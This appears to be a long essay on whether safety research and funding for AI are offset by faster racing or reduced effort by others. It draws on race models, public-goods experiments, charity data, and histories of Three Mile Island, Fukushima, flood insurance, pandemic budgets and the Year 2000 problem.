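Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so a state that is behind may catch up. In every period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. More powerful versions are more likely to win, but the state understands them less well. A safety discovery lowers the risk of any given version but also makes the more powerful ones more attractive. The question here is how powerful a version a state is willing to deploy, whereas the dangerous valley described earlier concerned whether a company deploys at all.

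An example, again with invented numbers, shows how this can cancel out a real advance. A developer values winning at 100 and a disaster at −1,000. Its cautious version has a 50% chance of winning and a 2% chance of causing a disaster, while its powerful version has chances of 80% and 8%. The cautious version is worth 50 − 20 = 30 and the powerful one 80 − 80 = 0, so the developer chooses the cautious version.

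Now researchers find a method that cuts the risk of both versions by 75%. The cautious version is then worth 50 − 5 = 45 and the powerful one 80 − 20 = 60, so the developer switches to the powerful version, which has a 2% chance of disaster. The research worked as intended and the developer is better off, but the risk to everyone else is the same as before.

| Cut in the risk of both versions | Version the developer chooses | Chance of disaster |
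|---|---|---|
| None | Cautious | 2% |
| 40% | Cautious | 1.2% |
| 60% | Powerful | 3.2% |
| 75% | Powerful | 2% |
| 90% | Powerful | 0.8% |

Work that takes the field from a 40% cut to a 60% cut nearly triples the danger, while work that takes it from 60% to 90% reduces the danger by three-quarters. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety gains can raise total risk up to a certain level of safety, beyond which further gains always lower it. States reach that level sooner when they are bitter rivals, because they need less reassurance before using the riskier versions.

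Letting a state that is behind catch up can also reduce the danger. A bitter rival that is close enough to win by cutting corners may deploy an unsafe system, and it has less need to do so once it has caught up. If the rivalry is milder, or the state is too far behind to win, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety gain faster development might undo. In its model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from the first AI that can automate AI engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but if any company causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything.

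Gan chose the inputs so that the companies use half their computing power this way, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, the speedup cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. In the terms used earlier, that is like a response rate of about −0.3.

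When Gan made safety research 25% less productive, the companies also raced faster, spending 95% of their computing power on capabilities, and the risk rose to 89%. A month of delay is worth less when safety research makes little progress in that month or has already removed most of the danger, so the incentive to wait is greatest somewhere between these two cases.

This differs from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where faster safety progress always favours pacing. In that model, firms can avoid all danger by staying at the threshold, and they give up less by doing so when safety progress is faster. In Gan's model, companies face some danger at every level of capability, and they have less reason to wait once safety research has removed much of it. Which model is closer to the truth matters to funders of safety research, because it could determine whether faster safety progress leads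 developers to slow down or speed up.

In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a rule for all three. If every company adopted the pace that is best for them jointly, the risk would fall to 6%. If only one did, its rivals would cut the share of their computing power used for capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from the common rule. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

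### Subsidies and cheaper computing power

A government or charity could try to help by giving a careful company money or cheap computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study how such subsidies affect a race between developers. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that harms them all.

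Cheaper computing power for everyone lets developers buy more safety and more performance. This makes models safer if safety gets only slightly harder as performance rises, but more dangerous if it gets much harder. Suppose that, for a model of fixed performance, safety grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it, that performance grows in the same way, and that a model starts with a 90% chance of causing no disaster. If its developer doubles the computing power spent on each, that chance rises to about 91% in the first case and falls to about 86% in the second.

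A subsidy for one developer is less predictable. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety takes a lot of work. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes things worse, partly because the rival cuts corners to keep up. A very large subsidy works because the rival can no longer compete, which lets the favoured developer be careful. A moderate subsidy can also work if the rival believes safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

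Surprisingly, if developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it can be better to subsidise the less worried one. That developer gains a lead and feels less pressure, while its more worried rival is less willing to cut corners in response. Jensen and colleagues got their results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameter values, so the results might not hold for every combination.

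### Rules that cover only part of the industry

Companies at different stages of production can also leave safety to each other. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can make the product safer, which raises the revenue they share, but each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the last.

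If the companies split the revenue equally, with costs and revenue taken from one of the paper's examples, each adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation, so the product reaches 0.5. A government then requires the specialist to ensure that the finished product reaches at least 0.49. This looks harmless because the product is already safer than that.

The general developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops working on safety. The specialist does all the work and barely breaks even, which is slightly better than leaving the market. The product ends at 0.49, less safe than before. The specialist has added 0.24 units and the general developer has withdrawn 0.25, a response rate slightly below minus one.

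Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires in this way whenever costs rise as they do here and the two companies share revenue. The effect disappears if the rule requires at least as much safety as the companies would have chosen without it. Rules for both companies can do much better. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to make that bargain without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

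### When developers misjudge the danger

In most of these models, developers know how dangerous the technology is. Real developers respond to how difficult alignment appears, which may be very different from how difficult it is. In the earlier example with safety advancing at half speed, suppose the true hazard is 12% a year but both firms believe it is 3%. They will race, even though pacing would be the only lasting pattern if they knew the true hazard. A warning shot that corrected their estimate could make them stop, while a quick repair that hid the problem could keep them racing.

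None of the models explains how such estimates change, for example after an alarming test result or an accident, or as people grow used to bad news. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also fixes the speed of safety progress in advance, so frightened firms can slow down but cannot hire more safety researchers. The models therefore show what developers would do at a given level of apparent danger, but not how much one researcher or grant would change that level.

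The sizes of the effects are uncertain as well. Gan took the 75% risk of catastrophe from a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the commercial incentive at whatever value made companies race at the assumed speed. With a 25% risk, moving from racing to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Researchers have watched volunteers play a simplified race in the laboratory, but the volunteers do not have a company's investors, customers or rivals.

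## What experiments and field studies have measured about crowding out

Economists have measured crowding out mainly in games that volunteers play for money and in the financial accounts of charities. The results from these two settings differ greatly, so how much crowding out to expect in AI safety depends heavily on which setting it resembles more.

### Forced contributions to a shared fund

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the neutrality theorem under conditions meant to favor it. He put economics students in groups of three and gave each student seven tokens. A table showed how much a student would earn for each combination of their own and their partners' contributions to a shared fund. The equilibrium was for each student to contribute three tokens, but six each would have been best for the group.

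Other students played the same game with a tax of two tokens, which went into the fund automatically. If the theorem held, they would add one token of their own and the average would stay at three.

The main comparison involved 72 of the 108 students, who each played 20 rounds. Untaxed players contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and taxed players contributed 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax therefore raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, a response rate of −0.715. In the last round with each set of partners, when generosity could no longer influence those partners' later choices, the rate was −0.84.

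Part of the 0.57 arose because the tax set a minimum contribution of two tokens. Untaxed players put in no tokens or one token about 16% of the time, and raising those choices to two would have lifted their average by 0.25. But taxed players were also more generous, choosing four or more tokens 39% of the time, compared with 26% for untaxed players. Andreoni suggests they were less afraid that others would exploit them, because everyone had to give something.

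Another 18 students played without a tax but had to contribute at least two tokens, and they also averaged 3.35. The two-token minimum resembles a safety rule that requires less than companies already do. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, such a rule made the product less safe because it applied to only one of two companies and the other stopped contributing. In this experiment the minimum applied to every player, and contributions rose.

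Later experiments found more crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* tried two sizes of tax and formed new groups every round. Its results were consistent with complete crowding out in two of three comparisons, but not in the one most like Andreoni's.

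### Whose money it seems to be

People respond to how a contribution is described as well as to its size. In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, 2005), each participant chose a charity and decided how much to give it. Some participants started with $18 for themselves and $2 for the charity, and others with $15 and $5. If crowding out were complete, a person who would have added $5 in the first case would add only $2 in the second.

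Although the payoffs were identical, crowding out was close to zero among participants who were shown only the starting amounts and nearly 100% among those who were told that the charity's share was a tax on their own $20.

If companies behave the same way, they may cut their own testing when a levy on them pays for a government testing institute, but not when a foundation pays for the same tests. But wording probably affects a company's finance department less than it affects a volunteer with $20.

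In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman removed every reason to give except the satisfaction of giving. For each dollar a participant gave to a charity, the experimenter gave a dollar less, so the charity received the same amount whatever the participant did. Participants still gave about 20% of their money on average.

An experiment described in IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* tested whether crowding out depends on how much others already give. Participants could spend some of their $40 on books for a child whose house had burned down, and a foundation would give between $4 and $48. Participants cut their own giving by the full amount of any increase in the foundation's gift when that gift was small, but by less than the full amount when it was large.

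The earlier numerical example of difficulty worlds assumed the opposite, that others withdraw more where total effort is higher. If others offset everything in the easy world, a contribution there would be worth nothing, although the example made it the best place to contribute. The example's assumption is still reasonable if nobody in that world gives voluntarily.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

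Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied how people cooperate to avoid a catastrophe. They put 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

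The average number of chips needed was always 150, but some groups knew this exactly and others knew only a range. Players could make nonbinding announcements in advance of how many chips they meant to buy.

| Chips needed | Average bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
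| 140–160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups had a 30–80% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from ten chips to twenty.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width W, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. Buying the chip therefore pays only if W is below about 15.8. In the wider ranges, each player would rather leave the expensive chips to others.

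Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not harm cooperation in this way. The size of the loss still matters. If it were €100 instead of €15, buying chips would be worthwhile even with a range of 100–200. The size of the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's race between two states, but not here, because each chip makes its buyer safer. The effort AI safety needs is far less certain than any range in the experiment, but the possible loss is also far greater, so we can't tell from the game whether contributing to AI safety would be worthwhile for the contributor.

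When players know the threshold well, an outside contribution could also displace an equal amount of their own. If an outsider had given 10 chips to a group that knew it needed 150, the players would have had good reason to stop at 140. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, but the example suggests that a contribution may add least where cooperation already works best.

### When a warning arrives halfway

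In a newer experiment, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell reduced the uncertainty during the game. They put 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, the players paid into a fund to prevent a catastrophe that would cost them 90% of their remaining money.

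Groups that knew they needed $120 paid $119 on average, while groups told only that they needed between $0 and $240 paid $101.40. Some of the groups facing this uncertainty received an unexpected warning after round five. Those given a vague warning, which narrowed the range to $84–156, paid an average total of $109.40, and their payments after the warning were not significantly higher than those of groups without one. Those given a precise warning, which narrowed the range to $108–132, paid an average total of $124.20, and their payments after the warning were clearly higher than those of groups without one.

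Even with the precise warning, a group that paid the average amount had only about a 68% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Groups given this warning had paid about as much in the first five rounds as groups that knew the threshold, so the experiment does not show whether a warning can help a group avoid the catastrophe after paying too little early on.

An AI failure that frightens people but leaves them unsure how much safety work they need may resemble the vague warning. A test that shows the capability level at which a safeguard fails would be closer to the precise one. The players could also trust the warning completely, whereas AI companies and governments would argue about what it meant.

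### Safety in a laboratory AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported a game in which pairs of online volunteers played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

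A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in the three versions of the game.

In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 units each with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 with 60% and 7 with 90%. Yet the 338 players in the analysis still chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both of the higher risks, compared with 64% at the lowest.

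Fernández Domingos and Han had said in advance that they would test for a difference between the 60% and 90% versions, and they found none. They added the 10% version later. South Africans made up 69% of its players, compared with 23% in the 60% version, so the risk level may not explain all of the eight-point difference. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

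The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, which corresponds to roughly a 67% chance after an Unsafe choice and 46% after a Safe one. One more Safe choice by a player was therefore associated with about 0.2 more Safe choices by the rival in the next round. This is only an association, and it was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis planned in advance.

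The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some situations, but the pattern depended on their earlier choices. The statistical evidence for it also depended on whether the analysis included their first choice.

The game also left out the most worrying feature of an AI race, which is that one player's recklessness can endanger the others. Even so, players hardly responded to a higher risk of losing their own earnings. If companies behave similarly, evidence that AI is more dangerous may do little to slow a race unless each company can also see its rivals slowing down.

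### What real donors do

Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined the results of earlier studies in *Government support and charitable donations* (2016). An extra dollar of government support was associated with a $0.64 fall in private donations in experiments, but a $0.06 rise in data from outside the laboratory. About two-thirds of all estimates showed crowding out, and one-third showed crowding in.

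One reason for the gap is that players in a laboratory know exactly what others have contributed, while many donors don't know how much a charity gets from the government. A government grant can also persuade donors that a charity is good. But some of what looks like crowding in may have another cause. After a flood, for example, governments and donors can both give more without responding to each other.

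IZA World of Labor describes two studies that tried to avoid this problem. One followed 5,000 British charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005, and compared those that won with those that lost. The grants did not reduce the charities' other income, and medium-sized charities gained a little more from other sources.

The other study found that when American states used lottery revenue to pay for education, private donations to education fell by 8%. If donors had been giving $100 million and the lottery provided $400 million, an 8% fall would be $8 million, or two cents for each lottery dollar, which is a response rate of −0.02 rather than −0.08. Donations fell partly because some states advertised what the lottery was paying for.

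Evidence on volunteering is relevant to AI safety, which also depends on what people choose to work on. A study of 24 rich countries between 1981 and 2000 found that people were less likely to volunteer when social spending rose. Most other comparisons between countries have found little sign of this, but they did less to separate the effect of spending from that of lasting cultural differences.

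Donors can also move to a neighbouring cause. In *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?*, De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2018) rejected the crowding-out hypothesis and found signs that government spending shifts donors towards the environment, international aid and the arts. If a safety donor moves from one neglected safety problem to another, a negative response rate for the first project overstates the loss to AI safety.

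Large AI safety funders probably resemble the laboratory players more than ordinary donors do, in that there are few of them and they can find out what the others are funding. The average for ordinary charities may therefore understate displacement among these funders. But an organisation can also value having its own programme, which would reduce displacement.

### Charities that raise less money

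Donors sometimes give less because the charity is asking less. In a 2011 study of a panel of charities, Andreoni and Abigail Payne found crowding out of 73%, which they traced to charities cutting back their fundraising after receiving government grants. At that rate, a $1 million grant leaves a charity only $270,000 better off. According to IZA World of Labor, studies of this type that find large effects attribute them entirely to reduced fundraising.

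The same could happen to a non-profit that tests AI models. If one large grant covers its budget, its director may stop applying to other funders. A donor could guard against this by paying for fundraising or releasing part of the grant only when others give too. This would also matter less if the other funders spent the money on different safety projects, though ordinary donors whom nobody asks may keep theirs.

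### Public research money and private research

Government research funding seems to draw in private money. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, studied industries in rich countries and individual firms in France. Governments may support industries that were going to grow anyway, which could make a simple comparison misleading. The researchers therefore used changes in research spending that they could predict from defence budgets, which depend less on an industry's commercial prospects.

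One study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5–6% more of their own money on research. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

Converting these percentages into a response rate depends on how much companies spend relative to the government. If they spend twice as much, a 5–6% increase in their spending equals $1.00–1.20 for each extra public dollar. ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute in Washington, used an earlier and slightly lower estimate for American defence research and also found about one private dollar for each public dollar.

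Applying the percentages to AI safety without further evidence would be a mistake. If companies spent twenty times as much on safety as governments did, the same arithmetic would give at least $10 of private safety work for every public dollar, and nothing in the study supports so large an effect.

The private research that follows public spending may also go mostly towards capabilities rather than safety. Suppose a public dollar spent on AI safety draws in one private dollar, of which 25 cents goes to safety and 75 cents to making models more capable. If a dollar of capabilities research does half as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good, the public dollar is worth about 88 cents. Safety research is most likely to have this effect when it gives companies knowledge they can use in products, as defence research does.

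### The measured rates in the formula

The value of a contribution is P_E × (1 + r), where P_E is the value of an extra unit of total effort and r is the response rate. The last column shows how much of each unit contributed remains, or how much others add to it. It doesn't count any value the displaced money has elsewhere.

| Setting | Response rate (r) | Change in total effort per unit (1 + r) |
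|---|---|---|
| Gift to charity described as a tax (Eckel and colleagues) | About −1 | About 0 |
| Charities that cut fundraising (Andreoni and Payne) | −0.73 | 0.27 |
| Token game with a tax (Andreoni) | −0.715 | 0.285 |
| Average of experiments (*Government support and charitable donations*) | −0.64 | 0.36 |
| Same gift with no mention of tax (Eckel and colleagues) | About 0 | About 1 |
| Average outside the laboratory (*Government support and charitable donations*) | +0.06 | 1.06 |
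| Public research funding (ITIF) | About +1 | About 2 |

A contribution could therefore be worth anything from almost nothing to twice what a simple count suggests. Without the extremes, the rates range from −0.73 to +0.06, which changes the contribution's value by a factor of about four. In the earlier example of difficulty worlds, P_E was about twenty times different between the easy world and the hard world that looked hard. Those figures were invented, but if they were right, misjudging how much effort the world needs and gets would matter more than choosing the wrong rate from the middle of this table.

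That changes when displacement is nearly complete. At a rate of −0.9 a contribution keeps a tenth of its value, and at −0.99 only a hundredth. Work that a company would otherwise fund could fall in this range, and none of these studies measures displacement precisely enough to distinguish the two rates.

The table also leaves out most of what happens when a contribution changes how dangerous AI looks. The nearest measurement comes from the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues. Groups that received a precise warning paid $22.80 more over the whole game than groups that received no warning, though a small part of that gap had opened before the warning came. An equal share of the expected $120 was $20 a player, so the warning added roughly as much as one extra player paying a full share.

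## What past disasters did to safety effort

Past disasters show how governments, companies and households respond to danger, and the records cover much longer periods than any experiment. Some disasters led to safety efforts that have lasted for decades, while others led to a burst of spending that soon faded.

### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon thought such events seldom change policy on their own, and that they mostly strengthen a worry people already have or add to a run of similar events.

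Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined "focusing event" more precisely. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, it affects a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as policymakers. Officials therefore have little time to settle on a reassuring account before critics can use the event.

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the policy response depended largely on whether an organised group was ready to press for change. American earthquake scientists and engineers had the support of a federal programme and could use each earthquake to argue for better preparation. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims. Oil spill legislation had been stalled for years when the tanker Exxon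 Valdez ran aground in 1989, and Congress passed a new law the following year.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, so the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing water. They cut back its emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Around 144,000 people left the area. Yet the average dose to people nearby was about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

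Earlier, smaller failures had changed very little. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that valves of this type had stuck open nine times before at plants from the same manufacturer, which had not told its customers. In September 1977, an incident at another of these plants, Davis-Besse, shared several features with the later accident. A senior engineer at the manufacturer then asked for clearer instructions to operators, but nobody acted on the request. The commission thought that heeding this warning, made 13 months before the accident, could have prevented it.

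The accident led regulators and the industry to pay much more attention to small faults and human error. According to the NRC's own history, they had expected a serious loss of cooling water to begin with a large broken pipe. The NRC set stricter standards for training operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and opened an office to review faults reported across the industry. It also required plans for evacuating everyone within ten miles of a reactor.

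The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but it granted a full-power licence again in August 1980 and licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years. Utilities had placed their last orders for new American plants in 1978, although people often blame the accident for ending construction of new plants.

The accident's cost to the industry is easy to overstate. GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report by the US government's audit office, cites a survey of 35 older reactors. By the end of 1982, their owners had spent an average of about $58 million per reactor on changes the NRC had required after approving construction. Only about $15 million of this was due to Three Mile Island. Some of the rest followed a 1975 fire that disabled safety systems at the Browns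 Ferry plant in Alabama. At seven plants GAO examined more closely, about 35% of the money went toward meeting requirements that already applied to them.

Not all of this spending made reactors safer. GAO found that NRC staff had not analysed whether individual changes would substantially improve safety. One new requirement for testing backup diesel generators made the generators less reliable. Utilities usually complied even when a change was not formally compulsory, because delay would have cost them more. In October 1985, six years after the accident, the NRC tightened its procedure, requiring staff to show that a change would add substantial protection before imposing it. This made new requirements harder to add, but most of the existing ones remained.

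### An industry that inspects itself

Utilities also set up their own inspection body in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO describes its work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial US reactor still belongs to INPO. It has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, some on loan from utilities. Its teams visit each plant roughly every two years and compare it with standards that are often stricter than the law.

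INPO keeps its findings confidential so that plant staff will speak openly, but its assessments affect what a utility pays for insurance. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO can take the matter to the utility's board and eventually suspend the utility's membership.

The utilities have kept this arrangement because a bad accident at one plant would hurt them all. Each therefore has a reason to pay for inspecting the others, and is less tempted to leave a public good to someone else. AI companies would have a similar reason if they expected one company's failure to bring strict rules for everyone.

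Reactor operations have improved greatly since then. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, a typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s and none 30 years after INPO began. The NRC counted about 50 unplanned shutdowns across about 104 reactors in fiscal 2007, or about one for every two reactors. The number rose again in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO and its members took steps to bring it down.

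INPO isn't responsible for all of the improvement. A typical plant went from producing 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to 91%. A reactor that seldom shuts down earns more money, so owners would probably have made some of these improvements without an accident or an inspection body.

If the manufacturer had acted on its engineer's warning, the 1979 accident might not have happened and INPO might not have been created. This somewhat supports the argument that preventing visible failures can reduce later safety effort. But the engineer could not have known that an accident would do so little harm, and the next one might have been much worse.

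### Preparing for the last accident

In March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan, which disabled the cooling of several reactors at once. Three of them melted down. The Three Mile Island accident, by contrast, had started with a fault inside one reactor.

An NRC task force then reviewed American plants. It judged a similar accident unlikely in the United States and found no immediate danger, but it described the country's rules as a "patchwork" assembled "piece-by-piece over the decades". Three decades of reform after Three Mile Island had evidently left gaps. The task force wanted plants to be able to cope for at least eight hours without any mains or backup AC power, to keep their fuel cool for at least 72 hours, and to check their defences against floods and earthquakes every ten years.

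After Fukushima, the NRC ordered plants to add emergency equipment, but it turned down its task force's main recommendation, to replace its patchwork of rules with a coherent set. EcoWatch's *Fukushima Should Have Served as Wake-Up Call for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) reports that the NRC thought its existing approach did not need fixing, while critics blamed pressure from the industry and its supporters in Congress. In 2024, thirteen years after the accident, INPO issued a new standard on withstanding outside events such as extreme weather.

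### Flood insurance

Floods are common enough that researchers can measure the response to hundreds of them. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) compared American communities before and after floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration. His main data covered 1990 to 2007, when such floods hit 92% of the counties he studied.

Standard home insurance in the United States excludes floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it after a flood. Changes in the number of policies are therefore a reasonable guide to how worried people are.

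The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect a difference. When another flood hit the same community, the number rose and fell in much the same way.

One year after a flood, a community with 1,000 policies would therefore have about 90 more, and it would lose roughly ten of those each year. The risk of a flood had hardly changed in the meantime. Most communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood added little to what people could already have known.

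Communities that had stayed dry also bought more insurance if they shared a local television market with a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. Within a television market, it made no difference how far away the flood was or whether the two communities had similar flood histories. People also didn't buy more insurance after costly floods than after less costly ones. They seem to have responded much more to news of a flood than to what it implied about their own risk.

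Gallagher considers two explanations for the decline. People may forget, or those who remember may move away and be replaced by newcomers who may not look up the local history. The number of policies fell faster in growing communities, which supports the second explanation, but communities in counties with many new arrivals responded no differently from others. AI companies and government departments also lose people who remember an incident, perhaps faster than most towns do.

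Multi-year policies or automatic renewal could make the increase in insurance coverage last longer. But insurance pays for flood damage without preventing it, so even a lasting increase would do little for safety.

### Pandemic budgets

The main federal grant that helps American states and cities prepare for health emergencies began in 2002, soon after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. It pays for laboratories, disease tracking and emergency planning, which are useful against many threats.

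| Fiscal year | Grant, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 |
| 2003 | 918 |
| 2016 | 651 |
| 2021 | 695 |
| 2022 | 715 |
| 2023 | 735 |

The figures for 2002 and 2016 come from Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*, which also reports that funding for a separate hospital programme fell from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million in 2016. The other figures come from Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for more of this spending. Trust for America's Health (2024) calculates that, after inflation, the grant lost about half its value between 2003 and 2023.

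Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, but the regular federal grant for public health emergency preparedness rose by only about 6% between 2021 and 2023, less than inflation. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement* (2022) reports that the president requested $824 million for 2023. Congress provided $89 million less.

Congress spent enormous sums on the pandemic, but it did so through temporary emergency laws. State and local officials told GAO that federal money rises in an emergency and falls afterwards, which makes it hard to prepare for the next one. Much of the extra staff they hired during the pandemic was also temporary. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that states and local communities lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds between January 2025 and December 2026. That is more than fifteen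 times the regular grant for 2023.

Flood insurance and the preparedness grant lapse without renewal, whereas the rules made after Three Mile Island stay in force until somebody repeals them. But a rule may also keep requiring things that do no good, like the test that made diesel generators less reliable.

Unlike many of the nuclear reforms, the grant was suited to the next danger. Congress created it after terrorist attacks, but the laboratories and disease tracking it paid for were just as relevant to a natural pandemic. By the time one came, however, the grant was much smaller.

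### The Year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Banks, power companies and governments spent the late 1990s finding and repairing them. In 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. There were few serious failures on New Year's Day, and many people concluded that the money had been wasted.

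This conclusion is poorly supported, because New Year would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or the fault had been harmless. Suppose somebody had thought there was a 50% chance that the fault would cause serious disruption if left unrepaired, and a 90% chance that repairs would prevent that disruption. A quiet New Year should have lowered the first estimate only to about 47%. Without any repairs, it would have lowered that estimate to zero.

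Countries that prepared less for the Y2K bug provide better evidence of whether the work was needed. Italy did much less than the United States and also had few failures, which suggests that some of the American work was unnecessary. But Italian companies used software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired, and less prepared countries often relied less on computers. Some unrepaired systems did fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that mishandled the date miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

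This creates a political problem for anyone who prevents a disaster. Voters can see what the work cost but not the damage it prevented. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

The Year 2000 problem was unusually easy to take seriously before it did much harm. Engineers knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and they could set a computer's clock forward to see what happened. Each company would also bear much of the cost of its own failures. With misaligned AI, no one knows when harm would occur, and a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly elsewhere.

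### Sleepwalk bias

People often predict disasters as though nobody will try to stop them. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, calls this sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse, and the Year 2000 problem. He argues that most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe, but people worked hard to prevent it.

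Forecasts of disaster, taken literally, may be too pessimistic partly because predictions frighten people more than warnings do. People easily ignore a warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts, because they expect somebody to act. Those who want action may therefore say that disaster is likely, even if they expect people to listen and act.

Sometimes no forecast can be right once people have heard it. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody acts and a 2% chance if people do, and they act whenever the published forecast is above 10%. A forecast of 40% prompts people to act, which lowers the chance to 2%, but if the forecast is 2%, nobody acts and the chance stays at 40%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* therefore recommends conditional predictions, such as "40% without action and 2% with it", which remain correct however people respond.

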